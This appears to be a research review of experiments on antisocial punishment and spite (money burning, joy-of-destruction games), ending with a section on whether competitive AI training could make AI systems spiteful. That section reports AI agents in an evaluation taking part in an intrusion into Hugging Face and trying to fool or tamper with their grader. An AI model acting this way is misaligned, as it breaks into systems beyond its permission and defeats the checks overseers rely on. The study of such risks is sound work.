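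The choice of classification barely affects the comparison between cities. The share of punishment that was antisocial and the share that was perverse had a correlation of 0.93, and cities with a higher share on either measure contributed less. But the distinction shows that antisocial punishment isn't always harmful. Herrmann and colleagues had suggested that some of it might be meant to make the target give more.

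Fu and Putterman also found that the lowest contributors tended to give more in the next round, and the highest to give less, whether or not anyone punished them. After they adjusted for this, the effect of each punishment point from a higher contributor was 0.92 tokens in cities where punishment was less often antisocial and 0.33 in those where it was more often antisocial. Punishment therefore changed behaviour in both groups of cities.

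### Revenge

Herrmann and colleagues think revenge is a likely reason for antisocial punishment in most cities. A free rider who has lost tokens may suspect the highest contributors, who are the most likely to punish free riding. In the pooled data from all sixteen cities, players who received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next.

But the link was clear in only seven individual cities. Five of these (Boston, Nottingham, Bonn, Zurich and St. Gallen) had little antisocial punishment. Among the eight cities with the most, it was clear only in Samara and Seoul. Revenge therefore seems to explain some punishment of contributors, but it explains least in the cities where such punishment was most common.

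The 2021 re-analysis also includes a new experiment with 192 students at the University of Haifa. Some stayed in the same group, while others never met the same person twice and so could not take revenge on whoever had punished them. Both sets of students spent about the same on punishing people who had given at least as much as the punisher. In both sets, this spending did not depend on how much punishment the player had received in the previous round.

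The students who changed groups played in only five sessions, too few to rule out a modest difference. However, Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013) point out in *Homo homini lupus?*, their review of research on antisocial punishment, that some players punished contributors after the first round, when they had nothing to avenge.

### Rank

Sylwester and colleagues argue that antisocial punishment is a form of aggression driven by competition for status. People used to places where rank brings large rewards may be more willing to pay to lower someone else's standing. Two findings from other experiments support this explanation. When players could only express disapproval, without reducing anyone's earnings, they directed it at low contributors and not at high ones, so players who punish high contributors seem to want to hurt them financially. Free riders were also less willing than cooperative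 players to pay for information about what others had contributed, which suggests that free riders who punish do not much care whether the target deserves it.

The argument is weaker if rank means earnings. Someone who punishes a higher contributor has already earned more than that person in the round. Players trying to climb the rankings would punish lower contributors, who earn more than they do, or equal contributors, who would fall two tokens behind if the player spent one token punishing them. Eriksson and colleagues found that players punished the group's median contributors least.

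Nobody in the experiment could tell who had punished whom, so punishing could not build a reputation for aggressiveness there. If rank means such a reputation, as Sylwester and colleagues also suggest, the explanation has to assume that students brought in a habit that benefits them elsewhere, which is the mismatch argument applied to antisocial punishment.

The cost of punishment provides another test of the competitive motive, because punishing no longer improves a player's relative position when it costs as much as it takes away. In public goods games run by Martijn Egas and Arno Riedl, 28% of punishments fell on more cooperative players when punishing was cheap. The share fell to 18 to 22% when punishment cost as much as it removed, and to 13% when it cost three times as much. Some of these punishers apparently stopped once they could no longer gain relative to the target, but others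 were willing to lose more than the person they punished.

### People who give too much, and outsiders

High contributors may also annoy people by making them look bad, which psychologists call *do-gooder derogation*. Craig Parks and Asako Stone found that American participants voted to expel group members who contributed a lot and took little, as well as the most selfish ones. In some societies where gifts create obligations, people turn down ultimatum game offers of more than half.

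If this were the main reason for antisocial punishment, the most generous players should receive the most of it. In most of the sixteen cities, they received less than players whose contributions were closer to the punisher's. In Haifa, however, players spent more on punishing someone the further that person's contribution was from their own, whether higher or lower.

The Haifa pattern looks like norm enforcement. The players who punished both low and high contributors gave about half their tokens on average. The 2021 re-analysis calls them "norm-keepers", though it allows that they might instead dislike inequality. But dislike of unequal earnings would not explain why they punished high contributors, who were already earning less than the punishers. A rule that everyone should give about the same would explain it. If many people in a city followed that rule, contributions there would be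 modest and stable, whatever people thought of free riding.

People enforce norms that benefit nobody. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, changed the public goods game so that contributing cost both the contributor and the group money. The option to punish still made people contribute more and left them poorer. In a second experiment, most participants thought it inappropriate not to contribute. Boyd and Richerson warned of this outcome, in which punishment upholds whatever is customary. Punishing a generous player can therefore come from the same disposition as punishing a free rider.

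Herrmann and colleagues suggest that antisocial punishment may also depend on whom people regard as outsiders. In societies they call collectivist, people deal mainly with close-knit networks of relatives and friends, so students there may have seen the strangers in their group as outsiders. Antisocial punishment was higher in more collectivist societies.

Experiments that create groups on purpose only partly support the idea that antisocial punishment is aimed at rival groups. In a study of Swiss army platoons described by Sylwester and colleagues, antisocial punishment depended on the target's platoon only when the platoons had to compete. Participants then mostly punished members of the other platoon, both free riders and cooperators. In another experiment, Japanese students did little antisocial punishment of either insiders or outsiders. The sixteen-city experiment had no rival groups,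 so the idea explains its results only if students saw the people they shared a fund with as members of a hostile group.

### Civic norms and the rule of law

Herrmann and colleagues looked for an explanation in two features of the societies, norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law. They measured the norms with the World Values Survey, which asks people whether tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging can be justified. A score of 10 means that these are never justified, and the countries in the study scored between 6.9 and 9.8. They measured the rule of law with an index of confidence in courts, police and contracts, based on many sources. The index runs from −2.5 to 2.5, and the countries scored between −1.2 and 2.0.

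Students from societies with stronger civic norms punished free riders more and did less antisocial punishment. Students from societies with a stronger rule of law also did less antisocial punishment, but they did not punish free riders clearly more or less. These results held when the analysis included both measures and controlled for the students' own backgrounds and contributions.

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal punishment and formal law work better together and are not simply substitutes. If they were, students from countries with weak courts should have been the best at policing each other, but they were not. Where people trust the courts, they may consider private revenge shameful, which would leave informal punishment mainly for those who shirk.

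The correlations are less secure than the number of students suggests. Two of the sixteen cities are Swiss, so the study covers only fifteen countries, with one score per country on each measure. The statistical analysis treats each group of four students as independent, which probably makes the evidence about countries look stronger than it is.

Countries with weak civic norms also tended to be poorer, less democratic and more accepting of inequality in power, and antisocial punishment was more common in countries with these traits. Fifteen countries are too few to separate these influences. Sylwester and colleagues emphasise income, arguing that scarcity makes people compete harder with their neighbours. They also call the link between antisocial punishment and the rule of law circular, because both describe how people in a society treat each other and neither obviously causes the other.

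### From students to countries

Using similar students everywhere made the cities easier to compare, but the students may not represent their countries. The best evidence that they do comes from Russia, where Gächter and Herrmann later ran a one-round version of the game in towns and villages and found high antisocial punishment in both, across all age groups. It was somewhat higher among people with a university degree, so student samples may overestimate how common the behaviour is.

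Other comparisons have found similar differences between countries. In a one-round experiment with Swiss and Russian participants, the Russians punished cooperators more. The option to punish raised contributions in Switzerland and lowered them in Russia, mainly because the highest contributors gave less. Participants in both countries accurately predicted how much antisocial punishment there would be, which supports the idea that the students in the sixteen cities had expected it too.

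American and Romanian students cooperated about equally when they could not punish. When they could, the Americans punished mainly free riders, while the Romanians often punished both cooperators and free riders.

Experiments in China have produced different results. In Chengdu, the option to punish raised contributions by 5.9 tokens, and antisocial punishment was only slightly more common than in Boston. But when Jia-Jia Wu and colleagues had students in Beijing play a two-person game like the one Dreber and colleagues used, the option to punish did not increase cooperation, and punishment was often indiscriminate. Either Chinese cities differ from each other or a city's ranking depends partly on the rules of the experiment. We can't tell which from a study that used one set of rules and covered only one city in most countries.

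Raihani and Bshary's concern that such games inflate punishment by giving players no other way to respond also applies here. When David Rand and colleagues let American players reward each other as well as punish, costly punishment almost disappeared. Nobody has repeated the sixteen-city comparison with rewards, so we don't know whether punishment would also fall in cities such as Athens and Muscat.

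### When anyone can punish

Rand, Armao and colleagues (2010), in *Anti-social punishment can prevent the co-evolution of punishment and cooperation*, removed the usual restriction that only cooperators can punish and only defectors can be punished. In populations without spatial structure, the most successful players punished cooperators and defectors alike, displacing both non-punishers and those who punished only one type. When players interacted only with neighbours, the most successful were defectors who punished either cooperators or nobody.

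*The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) also lets every type punish, in a game that people may stay out of. In an earlier model, *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007), the population cycles from contributors to free riders to loners, who stay out of the game, and punishers stop the cycle at the point where everyone contributes. If every type can punish, the cycle can also stop at other points.

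In the earlier example, contributors pay 1 token into a pot that triples and loners receive 1 token. Two contributors in a group with three loners earn 2 tokens each, twice as much as the loners, so they spread. If each loner pays 0.2 tokens for each contributor to take 0.6 from them, the contributors are left with 0.2 tokens and the loners with 0.6, so the contributors no longer spread. Free riders can keep loners out in the same way, by punishing anyone who withdraws.

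Each type therefore benefits from punishing whichever type would otherwise replace it, and punishing free riders is one case of this. Rand and Nowak found that selection favoured substantial antisocial punishment under a wide range of conditions, and that punishment no longer increased cooperation. They conclude that punishment mostly protects the punisher against potential competitors, and report behavioural experiments consistent with this.

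Their result assumes that new strategies rarely appear. *Punishment Does Not Promote Cooperation Under Exploration Dynamics* (2014) reaches the same conclusion for populations whose members often try strategies at random.

Competition between groups only partly offsets the effect of antisocial punishment. *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (Powers, Taylor and Bryson, 2012) presents a model in which antisocial punishment makes cooperation less likely to evolve even when groups compete. Cooperation can still evolve in the model if groups are small and last a long time. The advantage that Boyd and colleagues' 2003 model gave to groups with many punishers therefore depends partly on free riders being unable to retaliate.

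Julián García and Arne Traulsen replied in 2012 that the collapse of cooperation in Rand and Nowak's model depends on loners being able to punish. If defectors are the only ones who can punish cooperators, selection favours cooperation again. In the example, free riders already displace contributors without punishing them, so punishing them gives free riders no protection.

The disagreement is therefore about whether people who stay out of a joint project can attack those who take part with little loss to themselves. Raiders who attack a farming village can, but someone who merely declines to join a fishing crew has less opportunity to do so. The model also does not apply directly to the sixteen cities, where every student had to take part.

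*Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) made every possible strategy available from the start. Punishment that depends on several people acting together could still emerge, as in the 2010 model of Boyd, Gintis and Bowles. But those who punished cooperators could also coordinate, which limited how long cooperation lasted.

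*The social benefits of "anti-social" punishment* reports that punishing cooperators can support cooperation when people who cooperate only with cooperators punish those who cooperate with everyone. Free riders benefit from unconditional generosity, so discouraging it leaves them with fewer people to exploit. This makes the sixteen-city evidence harder to interpret, because some punishment of generous players could have spread because it supported cooperation. That explanation does not fit the data well, though, since groups with more antisocial punishment contributed less.

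Other replies involve reputation. Sylwester and colleagues describe simulations by Traulsen and colleagues in which individuals could learn how others had behaved. Selection then removed all punishment except that of free riders. Podder, Righi and Pancotto (2021), in *Reputation and punishment sustain cooperation in the optional public goods game*, likewise found that reputation and punishment together could sustain cooperation in the game with loners. A contributor known to punish free riders can deter them in advance, but someone known to punish contributors drives away cooperative partners.

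Sylwester and colleagues note that the simulations leave out a reputation for punishing cooperators. A free rider known for punishing contributors might escape punishment, because others would expect retaliation. The students in the sixteen cities could acquire neither kind of reputation.

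## Whether people harm others without provocation

A student in Athens who punished a generous player may have acted out of revenge, rivalry or annoyance at someone who gave too much. These motives are hard to separate in the public goods game, because by the time players can punish, everyone has done something the others might resent. Experimenters can remove the provocation by letting people destroy a stranger's earnings with no material gain to themselves, which economists call *money burning*.

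Explanations of spite and punishment differ on whether people will harm someone who has not provoked them. People who harm others only to enforce cooperation or deter mistreatment should leave an innocent stranger alone. People who want to outdo their rivals may harm the stranger, but only if doing so improves their relative position. People with a spiteful preference may give up something of their own to harm the stranger even when their relative position stays the same.

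### Excluding one motive at a time

A person who destroys a stranger's money may have any of several motives, and each needs its own precaution.

| Motive to exclude | Precaution |
|---|---|
| Changing what the target does next | The players meet only once |
| Gaining a reputation | Nobody learns who did the harm |
| Revenge, or enforcing a norm | The target has not done anything yet |
| Fear of being harmed first | Only one player can do harm |
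| Envy of someone richer | Both players start with the same amount |
| Getting ahead of the target | Harm costs as much as it destroys |

Some experimenters also hide who is responsible for a loss, for example by destroying some of the money at random. This removes one reason to refrain from harm, the shame of being caught.

The price of harm distinguishes a spiteful preference from rivalry. When it costs one unit of money to take one unit from a target, nobody can gain on the target by harming them. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments of Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, hardly anyone paid that price to harm a partner who had done nothing wrong. Most of the unprovoked harm at lower prices therefore looks like an attempt to get ahead.

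In most money-burning experiments, victims lose more than the destroyer pays, so players may destroy money to get ahead of others. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews these experiments and names only one, by Julia Müller and colleagues, in which each victim lost no more than the destroyer paid. Players could pay to reduce the holdings of their whole group, and almost nobody did when the instructions stressed that the group owned the money jointly. Müller and colleagues credit the idea of common property, but the price may also have contributed, because nobody could get ahead by destroying money.

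### Burning other people's winnings

Players in the first money-burning experiment had a grievance because they were treated unequally. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) tested 116 people, mostly students, at Warwick University. Groups of four placed bets for ten rounds. Two players in each group, chosen by alphabetical order of surname, received more money to bet with and then a gift. They began the last stage with about £11 on average, and the other two with about £6. Each player could then pay, once and anonymously, to eliminate the others' money at a price of between 2 and 25 pence per pound.

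Of these players, 62.5% burned somebody's money, and the average player lost almost half of their earnings. The proportion who burned money did not depend on the price, although the amount they burned fell by almost half at the highest price. Zizzo and Oswald consider the unchanged proportion an anomaly, since people should be less willing to buy something that costs more.

Rivalry, in the sense of wanting to beat the average of the other three players, would explain why people burned money but not whose money they burned. In a group of four, burning raises a player's payoff relative to that average whenever it costs less than a third of what it destroys, and all the prices were below that. A player with only this motive would not care whose money disappeared, but these players did. About 71% of the two richest and 81% of the two poorest burned at least as much of the richest other player's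 money as of the second richest's, and at least as much of the second's as of the third's.

Zizzo and Oswald call this *rank egalitarianism*. The test is lenient, since someone who burned all three other players' money equally would pass it. Still, a victim's rank correlated much more strongly with the amount burned (0.58) than in simulations of players who burned at random (0.16).

Poorer players also burned more of the money that others had received as gifts than of the money they had won by betting. The favoured players did the reverse. Zizzo and Oswald suggest that they expected others to burn their money and wanted to retaliate in advance. One explained in writing afterwards, "I knew I was going to be fried by the other players."

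In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo removed the fear of having one's own money burned as a motive by carrying out only one randomly chosen player's decisions. Almost half the players still burned money, destroying about 23% of the others' earnings. Many people therefore burn others' money even when they needn't fear the same, though we can't conclude that fear caused half the damage at Warwick, where up to three people could burn the same victim's money.

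Envy is hard to separate from a sense of unfairness, since the richest players at Warwick had usually received gifts. Zizzo and Oswald report that in a related experiment, people burned more of other players' money when the experimenters had created the advantage unfairly than when the procedure was relatively fair. In *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (Zizzo, 2000), favoured and disadvantaged players again disagreed about which money was deserved. The victims had done nothing wrong, but many burners seem to have objected to how the victims got rich.

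### Equal earnings and somewhere to hide

Abbink and Sadrieh designed the *joy-of-destruction game* to remove that objection in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2008). Forty students at Tilburg University worked in fixed, anonymous pairs and earned money by evaluating magazine advertisements. Each student was randomly given one to three advertisements per round, so partners could expect to earn the same. After each round, students could destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's earnings at no cost to themselves.

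In the open version of the experiment, players could tell exactly how much their partner had destroyed. In the hidden version, a random draw also destroyed up to €1.60, and players saw only the total loss. Players destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden one. In both, destruction rose sharply in the final round, when nobody could retaliate.

Players in the hidden version did not destroy more after they had lost more, which counts against revenge as a motive. The players who had earned the least did not destroy the most, which counts against envy. Abbink and Sadrieh conclude that people take pleasure in being nasty.

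However, destroying a partner's earnings was free, so it was not spite as defined here, which requires lowering one's own payoff. It also put the destroyer ahead by the amount destroyed. Partners with equal earnings have no need to catch up, but they may still want to get ahead. Abbink and Sadrieh reply that people generally dislike being ahead as well as behind, but this may not be true of those who chose to destroy. The sample was also small, with forty students in only twenty pairs.

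In *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009), Klaus Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann had two players with equal money decide, once and simultaneously, whether to pay to reduce the other's. Jeon and Mago report that each unit spent destroyed five. When only the players could destroy money, 10% of them did so. When chance might have destroyed the partner's money anyway, 25.8% did. Paying achieved less in the second case, because some of the money would have disappeared anyway, so the extra harm must come from having an excuse.

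Of the players who destroyed, 56% in the hidden version and 86% in the open one said they expected their partner to do the same. Those who destroyed without expecting to be attacked made up about 11% of all players in the hidden version but only about 1.4% in the open one. Some unprovoked harm therefore cannot be explained by fear, but this kind of harm almost disappears when others would know about it.

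A group, like chance, can hide who is responsible for harm. In *Nastiness in Groups*, Bauer and colleagues studied harm that cost the person who did it, among more than 10,000 people, including students, adolescents and representative samples of adults. Jeon and Mago report that the share choosing to harm rose from about 4% to 13% when people decided as part of a group. The share fell again when others could see each person's choice or when members had to justify their choices to each other.

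### Fear of being harmed first

When both players can do harm, a peaceful person may attack to avoid being attacked first. Jeon and Mago describe a *first-strike game* that Klaus Abbink and Thomas de Haan used to study this. Partners built up earnings over several rounds, and a player could pay to disable the other, wiping out the other's savings and ability to retaliate. When both players had this option, destruction reached 77.8%, most of it in the first round. When only one had it, nobody used it.

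Dora Simunovic and colleagues found a similar difference in a game that lasted one round. About half the players attacked when both players could, but only 4% did when the other player could not. When players could also buy protection, most of those who would have attacked bought it instead, apparently because they wanted to be safe rather than to hurt anyone.

Other experiments have found somewhat more one-sided harm. Esther Kessler and colleagues found that 15.5% of players used a one-sided power to destroy. In a study of more than 400 Americans by Subhasish Chowdhury, Jeon and Mago, about 11% reduced the income of a stranger they knew nothing about when they could not be harmed themselves. Participants in that study could harm others for free, so it can't show how many would have paid to do so.

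Chimpanzees resemble most of these players. Those tested by Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello mainly harmed partners that had stolen from them. If only a minority of people harm others without provocation, and chimpanzees do so even less often, retaliation may have evolved before unprovoked harm. Two species are too few to settle this, though, and capuchin monkeys behaved more like the Warwick students, taking food away from any partner that had more.

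### Scarcity

Sebastian Prediger, Björn Vollan and Benedikt Herrmann (2014) ran the joy-of-destruction game with livestock herders in southern Namibia. Each player could pay to reduce an anonymous partner's income. They compared herders from two areas with similar political, cultural and social backgrounds but different amounts of pasture.

| Share who destroyed a partner's money | Poor pasture | Good pasture |
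|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40% | 23% |
| Those who expected the partner to destroy theirs | 93% | 69% |
| Those who did not | 22% | 7% |

From these figures, about a quarter of the people in each area must have expected to be harmed, so scarcity does not seem to have made the herders more fearful. Herders in the area with greater scarcity were more willing to harm others, whether or not they expected to be harmed themselves. People who expected no harm account for about 11 points of the 17-percentage-point difference between the two areas. Some destroyers may have claimed to expect an attack to excuse their own.

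Prediger and colleagues think that long exposure to scarcity and competition makes people more antisocial. The theory of relative payoff would predict this if herders on poor land compete with only a few neighbours for the same grass. In the model by Patra and colleagues, refusing deals in times of scarcity helped a shared resource recover. Destroying a partner's money in an experiment doesn't help the pasture recover, so for the model to explain their behaviour, the herders would have to be acting on a habit that served them elsewhere. The herders were also not randomly assigned to poor land, and the two areas may differ in other ways.

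Lamis Saleh's study of Syrian refugees in Jordan had a similar result. People from camp districts with fewer facilities destroyed more, especially when the victim came from another district.

Competition may also provoke harm over a much shorter time. Johanna Jauernig and colleagues had people compete before playing a joy-of-destruction game. Winners did more damage to losers than other losers did. Envy cannot explain why winners would harm people they had already beaten, but the winners may have wanted to extend their lead or feared that the losers would attack them.

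### Burning the earnings of people who used a language model

In some experiments, the target has done something that did not harm the person deciding whether to burn the target's money. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) studied reactions to people who had used a large language model, an AI system that generates text and can often interpret images. In the first stage, people counted emojis in five pictures and earned 20 pence for each correct answer. Some had no access to a model, while others could press a button to see its answer.

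In the second stage, 491 people in the UK each received 40 tokens worth a penny each. They could keep the tokens or spend them to reduce a first-stage participant's bonus, with each token spent destroying five of the target's. The experimenters chose only targets who had answered everything correctly and earned the full 100 tokens. Participants decided how many tokens to spend in thirteen cases, and the experimenters carried out one of these decisions at random.

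| Average share of the target's bonus burned | Use that others could observe | Use that the target reported |
|---|---|---|
| No pictures | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| One picture | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| Three pictures | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| All five pictures | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Participants burned 9.8% of the bonuses of people who had no access to a model, which is the study's measure of unprovoked harm, and spent an average of about 2 pence to do so. They burned more from people who had used the model. Earnings cannot explain this difference, because every target had the same bonus, and using the model took nothing from the participants who punished it. These participants seem to have been enforcing a rule that people should earn money by their own effort, and those who rated the target as lazier tended to burn more.

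Niszczota and Grützner also report that people who claimed not to have used the model lost more than people who were seen not using it. They take this as a sign of distrust. The difference is less than 2 percentage points, and the first group did not lose significantly more than people who had no access to the model.

The method probably exaggerates the differences between cases. Participants considered use of the model on no pictures, one, two and so on, in random order, and may have thought they should treat each case differently. The task was also unusually simple. People may object less to someone who uses a model to draft a report than to someone who uses one to count frogs.

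### Who harms others, and who copies them

Even when they can destroy another player's money cheaply and secretly, most people in most of these games don't. Jeon and Mago call the evidence on which traits distinguish the minority mixed. Kessler and colleagues found that neurotic and extraverted people destroyed less, and people open to new experiences destroyed more. Nichola Raihani and Paul Deutchman found more antisocial behaviour among people who scored high on the Dark Triad of narcissism, psychopathy and readiness to manipulate others. In Abbink and de Haan's experiment, willingness to take risks made no difference.

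Some people who harm others are also generous. Of the Namibian herders who destroyed money, 16% also contributed more than the median in a public goods game. Some economists think such people enjoy influencing what happens to others, whether by helping or harming them.

Spitefulness is also probably not a fixed trait, since a person's readiness to harm others can change. Paul Lohmann and colleagues tested the same Chinese university students before and after the outbreak of COVID-19. Those more exposed to the virus became more antisocial, but no less generous or patient.

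Whether people harm others without provocation also depends on who the victim is. In Chowdhury, Jeon and Mago's study, revealing a stranger's political party increased destruction by both Republicans and Democrats. Simunovic and colleagues found no such effect when they divided people into arbitrary groups. Group membership therefore seems to matter only when it already means something to the people involved.

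Harm can also spread from one person to another. In an earlier study by Bauer and colleagues, adolescents in eastern Slovakia could destroy the money of someone from their own ethnic group or from the Roma minority. Those who saw their peers destroy money were more than twice as likely to do the same if the victim was Roma rather than from their own group. When their peers were peaceful, they treated the two groups almost alike. Participants' judgments of harm to Roma also varied more with the circumstances than their judgments of harm to their own group. They apparently learned from others' behavior what they could get away with.

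Spite might spread through a population because people copy their peers, which can make harmful behaviour common even if not everyone has a strong taste for it. Conformity helps sustain punishment in the same way in Henrich and Boyd's models. But people also copy peaceful behaviour, and the experiment does not show how long either effect lasts.

### Obedience, boredom and small sums

Participants in these experiments may also destroy money because they think the experimenter wants them to. They have come to take part, and destroying money is often the only active choice they have. Müller and colleagues found that people destroyed significantly less when they had another activity to do at the same time.

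*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants in 38 countries. On average, people took about 30% of opportunities to harm others and destroyed about 20% of the maximum possible. These averages include feuds and contests, where people have other reasons to do harm, so they overstate how often people act without provocation. In a single study, an authority's instruction to destroy raised the amount destroyed by 28 percentage points of the maximum.

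Tobias Vorlaufer tested whether participants destroy money mainly to please the experimenter, in which case they should destroy more when the experimenter knows what they have done. Among 480 people in rural Namibia, 15.8% destroyed money when they had to tell the experimenter in person, 29.8% when they were anonymous only to each other, and 19.4% when the experimenter could not identify them either. Having to face the experimenter therefore seems to have restrained people more than it encouraged them.

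The design of an experiment also affects how much people harm others. Karakostas and colleagues found that people destroyed more when they had to decide in advance for several possible cases, as in the language-model experiment. People also harmed others about 11 percentage points more often when the experimenter had given them their money than when they had earned it. Field experiments found more destruction than laboratory ones, so the behaviour does not seem to exist only in laboratories. Published studies reported less destruction than unpublished ones.

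Small sums make it cheap to harm others, but they do not explain all of the harm. David Masclet and Thibaud Rebière found that people destroyed slightly less with real money than with imaginary money, but responded in the same way to the price of destruction and to differences in wealth. In the Warwick sessions with the highest price, players spent an average of about 15% of their earnings on burning, which would be about £1.60 out of £11 or 90 pence out of £6, but they were reacting to unequal winnings. Among the joy-of-destruction and money-burning studies, Karakostas and colleagues found that people destroyed less often when it cost them something. Players in the first-strike game would not pay to harm a target who had no advantage to resent and could not harm them in return.

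## Could competitive training make AI systems spiteful?

Genes, customs and upbringing slowly shaped the dispositions of the people who burned strangers' money in these experiments. AI developers also keep what performs well and discard what doesn't, but they do it much faster. If certain kinds of competition favoured spite in animals and people, the same kinds might favour it in AI systems.

Macé and colleagues set out this argument in 2023. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences, a motivation that counts as a spiteful preference in the sense used here. It may be a general preference for harming others, vengefulness towards agents that seem to have done wrong, or hostility to members of a particular group. An AI system can have such a preference without feeling anything, as long as its choices consistently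 serve the goal of leaving someone else worse off.

The behaviour of a neural network depends on a vast set of numbers called parameters. During training, *gradient descent* repeatedly makes small changes to these numbers in whatever direction improves the network's score. In *reinforcement learning*, the score is a reward for the results of the system's actions. The indirect evolutionary approach describes a similar process, in which fitness corresponds to the training score and a preference corresponds to the goal that the system acquires. This goal can differ from the score, as a wish for revenge differs from reproductive success.

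### Why spite would be dangerous

Macé and colleagues expect spite to make conflict between AI systems more likely, because a spiteful system minds the destruction less and values victory more. Suppose two systems negotiate over resources worth 100. If they fight, each loses 20 and has an even chance of taking everything, so each gets 30 on average. Two self-interested systems would therefore accept any division that gives each at least 30. If each system instead subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own, each needs at least about 43 to prefer a deal to a fight, so fewer divisions are acceptable to both.

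| Share of the other's payoff subtracted (*s*) | Smallest share of the 100 each accepts | Divisions both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30–70 to 70–30 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 43.3–56.7 to 56.7–43.3 |
| 1 | 50 | 50–50 only |
| 1.5 | 54 | None |

Systems seldom know exactly what the other side will accept, so a narrower range of mutually acceptable deals makes their demands more likely to clash. Spite does not necessarily increase the expected harm from conflict, though, because opponents may give way to a system they know is spiteful. Macé and colleagues also worry that spite could stop systems that share human values from forming alliances against systems that do not.

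A spiteful system might also cause suffering when there is no conflict, because it values the harm itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where Macé and colleagues did this work, tries to reduce the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* extends its earlier focus on suffering caused by conflict to include spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness outside conflict. If developers fail to give a powerful system the goals they intended, the organisation would rather the system were indifferent to people than malicious. An indifferent system might destroy everything people value, but a malicious one could do significantly worse.

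### Four routes to spite

Macé and colleagues propose four ways training could produce a spiteful goal. Two closely match evolutionary explanations and need the same conditions.

| Route | What it requires | Training that could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Spite is a direct proxy for reward | A few rivals scored against each other | Games with a winner and a loser |
| Spite works as a commitment device | Opponents that recognise the disposition and give way | Bargaining games that resemble chicken |
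| The system imitates human retaliation | Examples of people who retaliate at a loss | Human writing, demonstrations and ratings |
| The system generalises wrongly from its training | No particular kind of competition | Possibly any training |

### Scoring systems against each other

If developers keep whichever agent scores highest, an agent can improve its chances of being kept by lowering the others' scores. Suppose two variants share a task on which each would score 10, and one gives up 1 point to lower the other's score by 3. It wins 9 to 7, and the developers keep it.

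The result changes if the developers pair many variants at random and compare their average scores. A saboteur scores 9 with a peaceful partner and 6 with another saboteur, while a peaceful variant scores 10 and 7 with the same partners. Sabotage lowers a variant's own score by a point whoever its partner is, and the partner's loss barely affects the competition. But if the developers count only victories, the saboteur beats every peaceful opponent 9 to 7, even among a thousand variants. Morgan and Steiglitz modelled this kind of pairwise competition, in which a larger population does not protect peaceful variants.

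Like systems ranked against each other, systems that have to win control of a limited resource have opposed objectives. Evolution may have favoured vengefulness, aggression and hostility towards outsiders in people for similar reasons.

Current training comes closest to these conditions in *self-play*, where a system improves by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. *SPADE* (2026) traces the method from the backgammon program TD-Gammon in 1995 to systems that played the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Researchers now use it to train language models to reason. *SPIRAL* (2025) describes training on two-player *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Stratagem* (2026) uses tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game, with rewards for winning. *GameSmith* (2026) expands the range to 29 families of games and 336 variants. These projects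 show that self-play is growing in research, but they don't show that it has shaped the most widely used systems.

Some methods called self-play involve little or no rivalry. In R-Zero, which *SPADE* describes, one copy of a model sets problems for another and gets a higher reward when the solver is uncertain. In SPIN, a model learns to tell its own answers from human ones, so it has no opponent to harm. Developers also rank variants against each other by testing them separately on the same tasks, which gives a variant no way to lower a rival's score.

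Zero-sum games have a further peculiarity, which weakens the case for this route. If a player's payoff is *u*, its opponent's is −*u*. A spiteful player that subtracts a share *s* of the opponent's payoff therefore maximises

*u* − *s*(−*u*) = (1 + *s*)*u*

In a two-player game with a constant total payoff, a spiteful player's utility is largest exactly when its own payoff *u* is largest, so it makes the same choices as a self-interested player. So does an altruist who values the opponent's payoff less than its own. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, report that players who give some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as they do also behave like self-interested players in these games.

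Zero-sum training therefore neither favors spite over the wish to win nor removes it. Which one a system acquires may depend on which is easier to learn, and the difference would show only outside zero-sum games, for instance when the system could accept a loss to harm a bystander. Spite gains an advantage in games where both sides can gain or lose together but the score depends on finishing ahead, as in the sabotage example. A negotiation scored as a win or a loss can be such a game.

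AI systems can also harm others in pursuit of a score, without any spite. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes how about 700 AI agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI evaluation in 2026. An independent investigation found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded the agents. This suggests the agents were focused on their grade, though it does not show how they acquired the behaviour.

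### Opponents that give way

A spiteful preference can also raise a system's own score by changing what its opponents do, as it did for the firm that made its rival produce less by producing more itself. Alger and Weibull illustrate the advantage of commitment with a game like chicken, in which each player fights or yields. If both fight, each loses 1. If both yield, each gets 2. If only one fights, the fighter gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

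Two self-interested players each fight two thirds of the time and earn 0.67 on average. A player known to be committed to fighting earns 4 against a self-interested opponent, who yields because getting nothing is better than losing 1. Mild spite is enough to create this commitment. If a system subtracts a share *s* of its opponent's payoff from its own, then against an opponent who fights, it values fighting at −1 + *s* and yielding at −4*s*. It always prefers to fight once *s* exceeds 0.2.

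In the stable population, ten in every thirteen players are committed fighters and the rest are self-interested. Both types earn 0.15, compared with the 0.67 that self-interested players earned before the fighters arrived. If opponents can't recognise a committed fighter, it has no advantage when it first appears, because it also earns 0.67.

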